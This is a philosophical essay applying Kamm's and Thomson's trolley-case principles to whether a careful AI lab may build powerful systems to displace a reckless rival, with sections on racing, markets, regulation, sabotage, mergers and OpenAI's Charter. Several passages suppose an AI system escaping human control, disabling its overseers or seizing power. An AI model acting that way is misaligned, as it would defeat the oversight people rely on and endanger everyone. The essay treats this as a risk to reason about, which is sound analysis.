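The line between permissible and impermissible rescues can be very fine. *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability* (Woollard 2008) describes two cases from Kamm's 2007 book *Intricate Ethics* in which a driver is taking five people to hospital. In one, the car's vibrations make rocks at the roadside tumble and kill someone. In the other, the road itself is made of loosely packed rocks, and the car dislodges them, killing someone. Kamm thinks the first journey is permissible and the second is not. Woollard suspects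 that many readers will have no firm intuition about the difference.

Norcross thinks the difference between direct and indirect harm has no moral importance. He imagines a general who can launch a missile to divert a meteor only by throwing a grenade into the launch room, where a scientist lies unconscious. The blast might kill the scientist directly, or it might shake the building so that part of the roof falls and kills him. Norcross does not see how the way the scientist dies could affect whether the general may throw the grenade.

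The exception also weakens the evidence from Lazy Susan. The rocks there were already in the environment, so Kamm might have to permit the rescue even if the turntable, rather than the five people's being safe, had dislodged them. A case without the rocks would better test whether the good itself may cause harm. If the safe place is so small that the five crush somebody who is already there, it is much less obvious that the bystander may swing them into it. This leaves a narrower claim that people may sometimes cause harm through something they disturb, even though they may not cause the same harm with the tool they are using.

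### Substitution and subordination

A principle this complicated needs a justification, and Kamm suggests that it reflects two ways a victim can be related to the people saved. When a bystander turns the trolley, the one person takes the place of the five as its victim. Kamm calls this substitution and thinks it can be consistent with respect for him. When someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, he is put in its path because he is useful to the five, which Kamm calls subordination.

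Toppling clearly subordinates the victim, but it is harder to see how Two Trolleys does, since nobody uses its victim. Kamm argues that whoever sends the second trolley treats direct harm to that person as less important than using a tool. In a supporting example of hers that Norcross describes, a trolley is about to destroy a tool that could save many lives, and a bystander can save the tool only by turning the trolley towards one person. Kamm thinks he may not do so. Ordinarily, nobody may kill a person to save a tool. If the tool's usefulness changed this, she argues, the people it could save would be passing on their importance to it and so placing it above the person on the track.

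Norcross replies that the importance of the person on the track also affects how important it is to save the tool. If the tool could only bring people some enjoyment, the bystander would normally turn the trolley to save it, but he must not if someone is standing on the other track. That person's presence counts against saving the tool, just as the lives it could save count in favour, and the many lives count for more. Norcross's reply will persuade someone who already thinks that we can add up the importance of different people, which is one of the points on which Kamm and her critics disagree.

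Woollard asks why directness should matter to subordination. The agent uses a tool in a way that takes a life whether a second trolley runs over a bystander or shakes loose a rock that kills him. Woollard notes that Kamm herself admits it is unclear whether the idea of subordination can justify all the details of her principle. Without a better explanation, the exception for indirect harm only restates Kamm's judgments about cases.

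The distinction is based on the idea of inviolability, a status defined by what others may not do to a person. Kamm holds that a murder victim keeps this status because the killing was impermissible. But if it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone would have a lower status, including the five. Woollard accepts this as a reply to the complaint that people who object to killing should want to minimise killings.

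She doubts that the appeal to inviolability shows that morality must contain a constraint on harming. She describes a rival principle that forbids both killing people and leaving them to die, unless avoiding this would burden the agent too much or every alternative would lead to at least as many deaths. This principle would make it easier to justify sacrificing anyone, but it would also give everyone a stronger claim to be saved. Kamm would need to explain why protection from harm reflects a person's worth better than a claim to rescue does. So the appeal shows only that a constraint on harming can be coherent.

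### Two threats at once

Kamm found a problem with the PPH by imagining that a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for the five. In the first Tractor Case, turning the trolley sends it into one person, and the impact on him stops the tractor. She thinks turning the trolley may be wrong here. Turning it does not by itself make the five safe, because the tractor is still coming, and the bystander needs the trolley to hit the one person to stop the tractor.

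In Tractor Case II, the trolley also kills one person if the bystander turns it, but his death does not help anyone. The trolley presses a switch as it turns away, and the switch stops the tractor. Kamm thinks it is permissible to turn the trolley, but the PPH as she first stated it seems to forbid this. The tractor still threatens to kill the five until the trolley presses the switch. The trolley's moving away therefore only causes their safety and does not constitute it, and moving away directly kills someone.

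She therefore revised the principle. In Tractor Case II, the flip side of the trolley's moving away is still that the five are free of *one* threat that would have killed them. That distinguishes this trolley from the second trolley, which never threatened them and only helps to remove something else that does. The bystander may turn the trolley as long as innocent means, such as the switch, take care of any other threats. Kamm keeps the stricter condition for cases in which the victim's being hit helps to produce the rescue: whatever causes the harm must already have a component of the greater good as its flip side.

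This revision leaves all six verdicts in the table unchanged, but it is closer than the original principle to Thomson's idea that the agent must do something to the existing danger. The remaining difference is that Kamm also lets the agent move the people away from the danger, as in Lazy Susan.

Kamm thinks the PPH is too permissive in another way. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people, and a bystander can turn it either towards one person or into a life-support machine that he owns. The machine is keeping five others alive, but he has no duty to provide it. Kamm thinks the bystander should turn the trolley into the machine, even though five people will then die instead of one. The one person could complain if the trolley hit him, but the five could not complain about losing help they had no right to. She concludes that saving people justifies harm only if someone would have a complaint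 about those people not being saved.

Norcross attacks Kamm's verdict on the first Tractor Case with a variation in which the trolley beheads the person on the side track, and his unusually large head rolls down a hill and stops the tractor. Norcross thinks this is morally the same as an ordinary trolley case in which the head rolls away and does nothing. Otherwise, he says, it would be permissible to decapitate someone only if it did no good. His objection counts against any rule that forbids a harm because it turns out to be useful. It doesn't affect Tractor Case II or her revision, since nobody there benefits from the victim's death.

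### The Loop case

Thomson's looped track raises a similar problem, because the bystander needs the trolley to hit the one person and stop, just as he does if he topples a man from a bridge. Thomson thought turning the trolley was still permissible, since an extra bit of track could hardly matter.

Kamm agrees with Thomson's verdict and has to explain why it is consistent with her verdict on Topple. She argues that turning the trolley frees the five from every threat they faced before the bystander acted. The trolley's return from the other direction is a new threat that the turn itself creates. Hitting the one person only stops this new threat from undoing the rescue. In the first Tractor Case, by contrast, the tractor was coming anyway, so the collision would have to stop a threat the five already faced. Kamm would not let the bystander give the trolley an extra push just to make sure it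 hits the one person, because the push would not move it away from the five.

She also offered an explanation based on intention, the doctrine of triple effect, under which doing something *because* it will have an effect can differ from doing it *in order to* bring that effect about. For example, you might throw a party for fun, but only because you expect your guests to feel indebted and help clean up. You do not throw it to make them feel indebted. Likewise, the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the one person, but does not intend it to. Kamm's *Intricate Ethics* incorporates both this doctrine and the PPH into a more elaborate one, the Doctrine of Productive Purity.

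In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao doubts that this distinction fits the Loop case. Someone who throws a party can plausibly have the goal of having fun, but a bystander can't plausibly have the goal of preventing a trolley from hitting people *from the front*, because he has just as much reason to prevent it from hitting them from behind. His goal must be to prevent it from hitting them at all.

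Kamm argues that someone who intends an outcome looks for ways to produce it and tries another if the first fails, which the bystander need not do. Liao replies with the example of a party guest whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The guest passes it, knowing that his enemy is fatally allergic. He didn't plan this and won't try again if his enemy declines the nuts, but he clearly intends to kill him. Liao also questions whether the distinction matters morally. If you invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant only because you expect him to insist on paying, you are taking advantage of him, even if your goal is to enjoy his company.

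Otsuka objects that turning the trolley in the Loop case does not by itself help the five, because the trolley would threaten them as gravely as before if it did not hit the one person and stop. He also adapts a case of Parfit's in which nobody is on the loop, but the trolley presses a lever as it goes round that makes someone fall from a bridge in front of it. Parfit reported that Kamm accepted turning the trolley even then. If so, it is hard for her to explain why a bystander may not drop the person directly. Otsuka concludes that Kamm has failed to distinguish looping cases from toppling someone off a bridge, and he very much doubts that anybody else will succeed.

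People also agree less about the Loop case than Thomson's remark about extra track suggests. Otsuka notes that respondents to Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test split roughly 50–50 on a similar case, while about 90 percent accepted turning the trolley in the ordinary one. The 42-country study found a smaller gap in the same direction.

These objections considerably weaken Kamm's account of the Loop case, but she could give it up without changing her verdicts on Trolley, Lazy Susan or Two Trolleys, because none of those involves a victim whose death helps the five. Henry Richardson, another of her critics, thinks turning the trolley in the Loop case is wrong. If she agreed with him, she would no longer need to distinguish producing a good from sustaining it, and her principle would be simpler.

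### Norcross on relying on one's own intuitions

Kamm tells her readers to consider their own judgments about cases rather than survey other people's, because she believes that one person accomplishes more by analysing their own judgments and trying to justify them. Norcross objects that her argument depends on some judgments that almost nobody shares, even among other non-consequentialists.

In Norcross's main example, a bystander has already turned a trolley away from five people and towards three, and can now turn it again towards one. Everyone Norcross described this to thought that the bystander may turn it again. Kamm disagrees, because a single redirection could not have brought the trolley to the one person at the start. Norcross asks what would happen if someone tied the two levers together, so that one pull switched both sets of points. Whether the bystander may harm the one person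 would then seem to depend on whether the levers are tied together.

He also thinks people's intuitions are unstable, and he has tested them on his students. When he presented the ordinary trolley case before Transplant, more than 95 percent thought turning the trolley was permissible, and about 85 percent thought taking the organs was impermissible. When he reversed the order, a larger majority objected to the transplant and a much smaller majority accepted turning the trolley.

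In another test, which he took from the philosopher Peter Unger, a trolley is heading for six people. Bystanders can save them by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. When the only alternative was to do nothing, between 65 and 75 percent of students thought this wrong in every class but one, where a slight majority thought it permissible. Other students were also given the options of turning the trolley towards three people or sending a second trolley, with two passengers, into the first. Between 75 and 85 percent of them thought using the man on skates was permissible. Yet all the students in both groups said the extra options should make no difference.

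These classroom polls were informal, but they are a good reason not to rest a principle on one person's reactions to very similar cases. They count most heavily against judgments such as the one about the two roads. They cast less doubt on the broader contrast between turning a trolley and taking someone's organs, which most students drew whichever case came first. Neither poll compared turning a trolley with sending a second one, so they don't show how many people share the judgment behind the third part of Kamm's principle.

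Norcross would not be satisfied even if everyone shared the intuition that sending the second trolley is wrong. He accuses Kamm of "fetishizing" causal processes when she should care about how people fare. He admits that he has no decisive argument against caring about causal routes, and that the disagreement may be a matter of philosophical taste. Kamm's principle gives no independent argument to someone who sees nothing wrong with sending the second trolley. The idea of subordination was supposed to supply one, but it is hardest to apply to victims whom nobody uses.

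## Ways one lab could displace another, and whether each redirects a threat

The careful lab assumes that building a safer system will displace the reckless rival's. This could happen in at least five ways. A consequentialist only needs to know how likely each is to work and what its downsides would be. Thomson and Kamm would also ask what the lab does to the rival's project, and what would kill people if things went wrong.

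To compare the five, suppose the lab displaces its rival, a catastrophe still follows, and we ask what caused it. We also assume, in the lab's favor, that the rival's project already counts as a threat. On Thomson's conditions, the lab redirects that threat only if whatever does the damage was already endangering people and the lab moves it without infringing a stringent right of the victims. Under Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH), people's freedom from the rival's danger is the noncausal flip side of the rival's project ending. Whatever the lab introduces to end that project is a mere means, and a mere means may not directly cause the harm.

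### Finishing first and restraining the others

Here the lab builds a very capable system before anyone else does, which gives it or its government a large economic, technical or military lead. The leader then makes its rivals stop through threats, bargains or control of something they need.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss a version of this plan in which the competitors are the United States and China. Some writers believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, but others doubt that the lead would be so decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and some analysts expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. If the doubters are right,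 the lab will have built a dangerous system without stopping anyone else.

Suppose the plan works and the leader can dictate terms. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself become dominant. The lab's own system would then cause the catastrophe, and that system threatened nobody until the lab built it. Thomson's conditions therefore don't cover the case. The PPH counts against the lab too, because the system is a mere means of restraining the rival and does the harm directly. This is like Two Trolleys, except that the lab builds the second trolley as well as sending it.

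The order of events also differs from that in an ordinary trolley case, where the trolley stops endangering the five as soon as it turns towards the one. The lab's system has to be powerful before it can restrain other developers, so for a time people face both that system and the rival's project.

The catastrophe might also be a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, make it harder to judge who is stronger, and raise fears of being overtaken. If a frightened government fired its missiles, the lab's system would not have killed anyone directly. The missiles would already have existed, like the rocks in Kamm's examples, so her exception for indirect harm might apply. But a government, unlike a rock, chooses to act, and it would be strange for the lab to worry less about provoking a nuclear war than about a smaller accident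 of its own. The PPH also requires the good to outweigh the harm, which limits how much the exception could excuse.

### Winning the rival's customers, staff and investors

The lab could instead outcompete its rival by selling better or more trustworthy products. Customers, researchers and investors would then favor it over the rival. The rival could no longer afford the computing power it needs and would build a weaker system, or none.

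Taking business from the rival is not in itself wrong. Kamm says she may compete with someone and make him lose his business to raise money for a cause, even though she wouldn't have to close her own business for the same purpose. She uses the example against Thomson's later view that a bystander may not impose on someone else a loss that he wouldn't bear himself. But the loss in her example falls on the competitor, whereas the careful lab also puts other people's lives at risk.

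Suppose a town has a reckless fireworks factory, and a careful manufacturer opens another to drive it out of business. The plan succeeds, but a year later the careful factory explodes and kills some of its neighbours. The manufacturer introduced a new danger instead of redirecting the first factory's, and the new danger killed them directly, so neither Thomson's conditions nor the PPH would excuse him. The town might still allow careful fireworks factories because it wants fireworks and considers the remaining risk small, but that reason would apply even if the first factory had never existed.

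A defender could appeal to Kamm's idea of a flip side. If a market has room for only one company, as with a single government contract, then the careful lab's holding the contract and the rival's not holding it are two descriptions of one fact, so the lab's success does not merely *cause* the rival's exclusion. But any deaths would come from the system the lab builds under the contract, not from its holding the contract, and that system's dangerous behaviour is not the flip side of anyone's safety. Several companies also sell advanced AI at the same time, so the actual market has room for more than one.

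A lab may also win over only some of a rival's customers, and a rival that loses half of them still has its system. Losing customers probably reduces the danger of misuse, which depends partly on how many people can use the system. It does much less to reduce the danger that the system will escape control, since a single running copy might be enough. A lab that cites its market share therefore has to say which of these dangers it expects to reduce.

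### Shaping norms and law from the frontier

A lab may hope to restrain its rivals by persuading governments and other companies to adopt laws or industry standards. Building advanced systems gives it evidence about the dangers and a reputation for expertise, which it uses to argue for these rules.

OpenAI stated the underlying assumption in its Charter, which sets out the principles for pursuing its mission. The Charter says the company must be at the cutting edge to be effective in addressing the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

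The company has since used its position in this way. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman told the council in September that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and called for global standards. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it was asking for restraint while continuing to develop the technology that gave it influence.

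Some effects of this strategy could count as redirecting. If a new law forces the rival to test its system properly, and the system later kills fewer people than it otherwise would have, the lab has changed the course of an existing danger. The same is true if competitors copy a safer practice, as Amodei hopes they will in a "Race to the Top". If the lab introduced nothing but such a law, neither Thomson nor Kamm would have much reason to object.

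But the lab also introduces the models that earned it a hearing. If one of them causes the catastrophe, the lab can't appeal to the good done by the law. The model helps to restrain the rival only indirectly, by giving the lab credibility that helps to pass a law restraining the rival. For Kamm, however, "directly" in the PPH describes how a means harms people, and the number of steps between the means and the rescue makes no difference. A model that kills people does so just as directly even if its only use was to get its owner invited to speak.

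A lab might reply that nobody would listen to it if it stopped building. This may be true, although it is hard to test, and governments also hear from academics and campaigners who have built nothing. Even if it is true, the verdict is the same, because in Two Trolleys the bystander has no other way of saving the five, and Kamm still thinks he may not use the second trolley. The lab has a stronger case if the law binds it too and it obeys, because it then exposes people to its models only until the law takes effect.

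### Stopping the rival's project with one's own AI

The lab could use its system to attack the rival's project directly, for instance by breaking into its computers to corrupt training runs or by disabling its data centres. Of the five methods, this is the most like sending a second trolley into the first.

The break-in is probably not what would make this impermissible on Thomson's account. Her condition about rights protects the people whom the redirected threat would harm, but the break-in infringes the property rights of the rival, who is creating the danger. Someone who wrecks a trolley to stop it from killing five people can justify the damage to its owner.

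What the attacking system might do to everyone else matters more. Software capable of defeating a well-defended network might spread beyond it and shut down hospitals. Any resulting deaths would come from a new threat, and the lab's tool would cause them directly. The attack might instead release the rival's half-finished system, allowing criminals to get hold of it and use it to kill. Those deaths would come from the danger that existed before the lab acted. Kamm's principle seems to permit the attack in that case, just as it seems to permit sending a second trolley to knock the first aside when the first then kills a man. So the same break-in could be permissible or impermissible depending on which system kills people.

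If the lab had a narrow program that could only erase the rival's files, using it would create no new threat to the public, and the objection from Two Trolleys would not apply. Kamm objects to sending the second trolley because it kills someone, and she does not object to using a harmless tool. But if a narrow program were enough to stop the rival, the careful lab would not need a system that could itself cause a catastrophe.

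### Joining the rival or taking it over

Finally, the careful developers could join the rival's staff, merge with the company or buy it. If they gain enough authority over training, testing and release, they can make the rival's system safer, or delay it until it is, without building one of their own.

This is much closer to the position of Foot's tram driver. There is one tram with one driver's seat, so a careful driver in the seat keeps the reckless one out without doing anything more. The argument that failed for the single contract works better here, because the person in the seat controls the thing that threatens people.

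If a catastrophe still followed, it would come from the project that was already dangerous. Joining that project or buying into it would meet Thomson's conditions as long as the careful developers had made it likely to kill fewer people, since taking a job or buying shares doesn't infringe the victims' rights. It would also satisfy the PPH, because steering the project away from its worst outcomes makes people safer in the way that turning a trolley does. Any harm the project did on its new course would therefore not come from a mere means.

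This conclusion depends on what the newcomers do. If their skills make the system more powerful but not safer, they are like someone who speeds up the trolley while steering it. Kamm does not permit an extra push in the Loop case, because the push does nothing to move the trolley away from the five. The same objection seems to apply to newcomers who add only capability.

Whether a merger redirects a threat also depends on how much of the rival's project survives. The merged company might improve the rival's existing model, or it might scrap that model and train a different one on the rival's computers. The first sounds like steering a trolley, while the second sounds like building a new trolley from the old one's parts. Thomson thought it was a mistake to demand precision about when a threat remains the same, but many mergers will fall between these two cases.

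Even when an act of this kind is permissible, nobody has a duty to put up with it. Kamm thinks a person on the side track may push the trolley back, although the bystander was permitted to turn it towards him. Similarly, a public that never agreed to the merged project could still try to shut it down.

Taking over a leading AI company is also very expensive, and the buyers most likely to have the money are already building AI. Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company that a consortium led by xAI had made a formal takeover offer in February 2025. Musk testified that having an untrustworthy person in charge of AI is very dangerous for the whole world. Altman testified that Musk's earlier demands for majority control had made him extremely uncomfortable,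 and that he had resisted a merger with Tesla because he didn't think it would have let OpenAI ensure that its mission was carried out.

The bid failed. If it had succeeded, its supporters could have said it moved a dangerous project into safer hands, and Altman would have said it moved the project into less safe ones. Either way, xAI was already developing its own models, so it would have been trying to redirect one threat after creating another.

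### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI's stated reason is its concern about late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

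The clause would have OpenAI stop because its rival is careful, which is almost the reverse of the careful lab's argument for building because its rival is reckless. If OpenAI kept the promise, there would be one fewer system in the world, and any later catastrophe would come from a project that was already under way. The clause doesn't cover what OpenAI should do if a reckless company is ahead.

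A company could consistently believe that it should race against reckless rivals and step aside for careful ones. Much would then depend on who decides which rivals are careful. The Charter doesn't provide for an outside judge, and a company has strong commercial reasons to conclude that its competitor isn't careful enough.

The kind of help OpenAI would give also matters. OpenAI's later *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as being about assisting other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them. Such help would make the leading project less dangerous. In the Charter itself, OpenAI promises to assist the project, which might also mean helping it finish sooner.

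The present status of the promise is unclear. On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None repeats the promise, and the statement doesn't mention withdrawing it. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This implies that OpenAI may have to wait, but not that it would give up its project.

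Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) interpreted the change as the end of the promise to step aside. OpenAI (2026) said in its June public policy agenda that the five principles shape how it builds AI and engages in public policy. Yet on 24 June its website still carried the Charter, including the clause. The statement of 30 November says that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. That view is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing. OpenAI has not clearly cancelled the commitment, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

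### Is the threat a particular system or the arrival of advanced AI?

The verdicts so far have treated the rival's system and the lab's system as separate threats. A defender's best reply is that there is only one threat, the arrival of advanced AI, which will happen whatever any single company does. On this view, a careful lab only influences how advanced AI arrives, so it redirects an existing threat, like the person at the switch in the trolley problem.

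The reply treats a threat as a kind of event rather than as a particular thing. Thomson's example of two presidents shows the difficulty with this. Irving, who can save New York only by dropping his own bomb on Worcester, could say that the threat is an atomic explosion over an American city, which will happen whatever he does, and that he only chooses which city. On that description, he does the same thing as Harry, who deflects the Russian bomb. But Thomson judged that Harry may act and Irving may not, so anyone who agrees with her has to reject Irving's description.

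A broader description would excuse even more. The surgeon in Transplant could say that death is coming to his hospital and that he is steering it from five patients to one. A defender may accept that Irving is permitted to launch his bomb, but then he doesn't need to show that the lab redirects anything, because he has already given up the distinction between redirecting a threat and creating one.

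The defender needs a description of the threat that is narrower than "an AI catastrophe" but broader than "the rival's system". They might compare AI development to a flood. Kamm includes a flood heading for a large city among the threats that raise the same question as a trolley, and nobody would ask whether the water diverted to a small town is the same particular threat as the water that would have reached the city. Perhaps AI companies draw on a shared supply of published research, skilled people, computer chips and investment. A careful lab that takes from this supply leaves less for the reckless rival, just as a channel dug through safer land leaves less water to reach the city.

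This is a better argument, because it gives a reason for treating two projects as parts of one threat. But it works only to the extent that the supply of money and talent is limited, so that what a new lab takes is lost to its competitors. If the lab attracts investment that would otherwise have gone into something else, or trains researchers who would not otherwise have worked on AI, it adds to the threat. The history of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suggests that a good deal of this happens, since each new company increased the number of frontier developers. It doesn't show how much of each company's money and talent would have gone to its competitors.

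Another way to test the reply is to ask what happens if the plan fails. If Harry's button doesn't work, the Russian bomb destroys New York and Worcester is safe. If Irving's bomb destroys Worcester but misses the Russian bomb, both cities are destroyed. Launching a new threat therefore risks the full harm in both places, which redirecting the existing threat cannot cause because it only moves that threat.

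By this test, the four ways of displacing a rival that involve building another system resemble Irving's bomb. If the lab builds its system and the rival carries on, both systems exist, which is why the invented risk of 20% rose to 24% when displacement failed. If careful developers join the rival and fail to change anything, there is still one system, although their work may have made it more powerful. Premise 3, that displacement will succeed, doesn't save the reply, because a lab that builds another system still creates a second threat even if it is certain to displace the rival.

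The reply is accurate about some of what a lab does. A lab that persuades its rival to adopt better safeguards does steer how the rival's AI arrives. But the fact that the same company also builds its own models doesn't make that description true of them.

### Harm through the AI's own conduct or through misuse

The PPH might still allow the lab to create a new threat if the harm were indirect, as when the harmless gas in Kamm's example stirs up deadly germs. In a note, she distinguishes introducing something with harmful properties of its own from introducing something that triggers harm by things already in the environment.

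A capable AI system would do much of its damage through things that already exist. It might shut down power grids, take control of weapons or pay people to carry out its plans. Read literally, the exception would excuse a lab whose system killed people with existing weapons, but not a lab whose system built its own. It is hard to believe that this difference could determine whether a lab is permitted to build its system.

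Kamm could avoid this result by pointing to a difference between the gas and the AI system. The gas would have harmed nobody if there had been no germs in the room, but a system that was trying to disable its human overseers would look for another method if it couldn't reach the power grid. The danger comes from the system, not the grid. Similarly, someone who frees a violent prisoner to help with a rescue isn't excused because the prisoner killed a bystander with a knife he found in the bystander's kitchen. Harm caused by the AI's own conduct should therefore count as direct.

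The lab could say that the AI is an agent that makes its own choices. People often hold someone less responsible for what another person freely decides to do. But whether an AI system can bear responsibility at all is controversial, and the lab would have shaped the tendencies that led to the AI's choices. The lab would also have introduced the AI to displace the rival, so it could hardly treat the AI as a feature of the environment.

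Not every accident would involve an AI system pursuing a goal. Suppose many banks use the same model, it makes the same mistake at all of them, and a fragile financial system collapses. The financial system was fragile before the lab did anything, and the model disturbed it without aiming to. This is more like the germs, and the case for applying the exception is stronger.

Misuse is harder to classify. Altman gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. People who want to create one exist independently of the lab, as the germs did, and the model would harm nobody without them. The exception seems to fit, and it covers foreseen harm, so it would still apply even if the lab could predict the misuse.

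It is doubtful whether the model is harmless in itself. The same knowledge of biology that makes it valuable to everyone else would give a murderer an ability he lacked. Giving people the ability to do harm seems worse than stirring the air near a hazard that was already complete. Kamm's examples involve rocks and germs, so they don't settle how her principle should apply to people who misuse a tool.

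If the exception covers misuse, a lab whose main danger is misuse has a better defence under the PPH than a lab that may lose control of its system. Thomson's conditions don't help either lab in this way, because what endangers the victims would still not be what endangered people before.

A lab could avoid some of these problems by building a shield. Kamm thinks that five people threatened by a trolley may put up a shield, even though the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, and that an impartial bystander may shield them too. She argues that a shield harms nobody unless something else hits it. AI that only finds and repairs weaknesses in software might count as a shield, and so might countermeasures against new pathogens. Altman calls for both. A system that would be dangerous even without the rival would not count, whatever its owner intended to use it for.

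### Harm that follows from stopping the rival

Some bad consequences of displacement would not come from the lab's system. Kamm imagines five patients who can treat themselves by harmless means. Once they recover, their normal breathing moves germs that kill another person. She thinks they may treat themselves, even though this creates a new threat rather than redirecting one. The harm follows from their being well, and the PPH permits harm that follows from a rescue more readily than harm from the tools used to achieve it.

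For example, the rival might close, and its researchers might join a third company that is no more careful. Or the rival might sell its unfinished model to pay its debts, and the buyer might misuse it. People may also lose a medical service that depended on the rival's products.

Some harms follow from the rival being stopped, whoever stops it. One can identify them by asking whether they would also have happened if the rival had collapsed on its own, for example after a fraud scandal. Its researchers would still have needed jobs, and its creditors would still have wanted to be paid. But if the careful lab's system escaped control, the harm would come from the means that lab chose.

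Thomson's account would treat some of these cases in much the same way. The rival's researchers and its unfinished model were parts of the existing threat, so a lab that drives them elsewhere has arguably redirected it. The loss of a medical service fits her conditions less neatly, because patients lose something that was helping them and no threat moves towards them.

The careful lab might also be left without serious competition and abuse its power. This could happen however the rival failed, so the abuse might also look like a consequence of stopping the rival. But it would be a further act by the lab. Someone who rescues five people and then robs them can't excuse the robbery as a side effect of the rescue.

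Even the lenient part of the PPH requires the good to outweigh the harm. If a rival's collapse only left some people without jobs and others without a useful product, a lab that had prevented a catastrophe could easily meet this requirement. If the lab's own system caused the catastrophe, the lenient part would not apply.

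## When the same people are at risk either way

In the trolley cases that count against the careful lab, the victim was safe until somebody intervened. The person killed by the second trolley would have lived if the bystander had left it alone. But a catastrophic AI system would endanger everyone, whoever built it. Because the lab and its rival would endanger the same people (a same-people case), the lab's defenders can say that nobody is in that victim's position.

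This defence does not depend on the lab redirecting anything. Imagine a trolley with bad brakes that has a 20% chance of hitting five people who cannot leave the track. A bystander can send a second trolley to knock it aside, but the second trolley then has a 5% chance of hitting the same five. By Thomson's test the second trolley is a new threat, and for Kamm it is a mere means that may kill people directly. Even so, it would be odd to insist that the bystander not send it. Kamm worries about subordinating one person to others, as would happen if the second trolley killed someone on another track in saving the five. Here the same five people are at risk either way, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else and that worry does not apply.

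### What a fall from 20% to 5% contains

Suppose again that the rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that the careful lab's has a 5% chance, and that the lab's system would fully replace the rival's. Whether building it would actually lower the total risk is a separate question. The man on the side track suffers a harm that would otherwise have fallen on others, whereas the lab's system exposes people to the same catastrophe they already faced, at a quarter of the probability.

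The lower figure still includes some outcomes in which the lab kills people who would otherwise have lived. If the two systems' failures are independent, there are four possibilities.

| | The lab's system would cause a catastrophe | The lab's system would not |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival's system would cause a catastrophe** | 1%: everyone dies either way | 19%: building saves everyone |
| **The rival's system would not** | 4%: building kills everyone | 76%: everyone lives either way |

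Building is nearly five times as likely to save everyone as to kill everyone, which is a strong argument for it. But if the lab's system does cause a catastrophe, there is an 80% chance that its victims would have survived if the lab had done nothing.

If the lab and its rival use similar methods and the danger lies in those methods, the lab's system might fail only where the rival's would have failed too. The lab would then never kill anyone who would otherwise have lived. At the opposite extreme, the lab's system would fail only where the rival's would have been safe, so there would be a 5% chance that the lab killed everyone when they would otherwise have survived. The total risk falls from 20% to 5% in both cases, so a consequentialist has no reason to care which is true. Someone who thinks people have a special complaint against whoever kills them might care a great deal, but nobody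 knows which case is closer to the truth.

### Bob's murderers and the surgeon

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a frequent topic, argued about this in 2025. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin wrote that nobody at Anthropic could point to a credible technical plan for controlling a system smarter than people. He thought ordinary professional ethics would forbid a company to keep releasing state-of-the-art models when its own chief executive estimated a double-digit percentage chance that the technology would cause human extinction.

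Another user replied that someone at Anthropic might put the chance of doom at 15 percent if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence and 30 percent if another company does. The user did not think most of Anthropic's staff reasoned this way but thought some of the most influential did. When someone objected that other companies might still build it, the user agreed that the net effect was not simply the difference between the two numbers.

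The ethical dispute was mainly between two participants whom others in the thread called Ben and Neel. Ben thought that racing to build something likely to cause extinction was wrong even if the racer had a good reason. If several people are planning to murder Bob, he said, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

Neel replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation to save a patient with a deadly illness. He thought the word "murder" obscured the issue because Anthropic would not cause extinction on purpose, and that introducing new risks could be reasonable if the overall chance of death went down. Ben answered that a surgeon who operates without consent acts wrongly, and that if the patient dies, the family can sue or press for a prosecution.

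Neither analogy fits the lab very well. Bob's murderer has failed if Bob survives, whereas the lab's plan goes best if nobody dies. The surgeon's patient has an illness, which nobody can persuade to stop, and has usually agreed to the operation.

A closer analogy would keep the wrongdoer but remove the wish to kill. Suppose a gang is about to fire a five-chamber revolver holding one round at Bob. You have a revolver with one round in twenty chambers, and the gang will let him go if you spin the cylinder, point the gun at him and pull the trigger once. You hope the gun doesn't fire, and you would lower his risk of being shot from 20% to 5%. If Bob begs you to do it, it is hard to see what would be wrong with it. If he tells you not to, you need a much better reason to go ahead.

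Ben would probably disagree with even the first of these judgments. He also described an assassin who will kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other, and he thought you should still be prosecuted for murder if you did. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice, in which a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, who will otherwise die with them. The captives beg him to do it. Williams used the story to criticise utilitarianism, but he thought that Jim probably should shoot. Williams's judgment seems more plausible, at least when the victim would certainly have died anyway and the captives want Jim to act.

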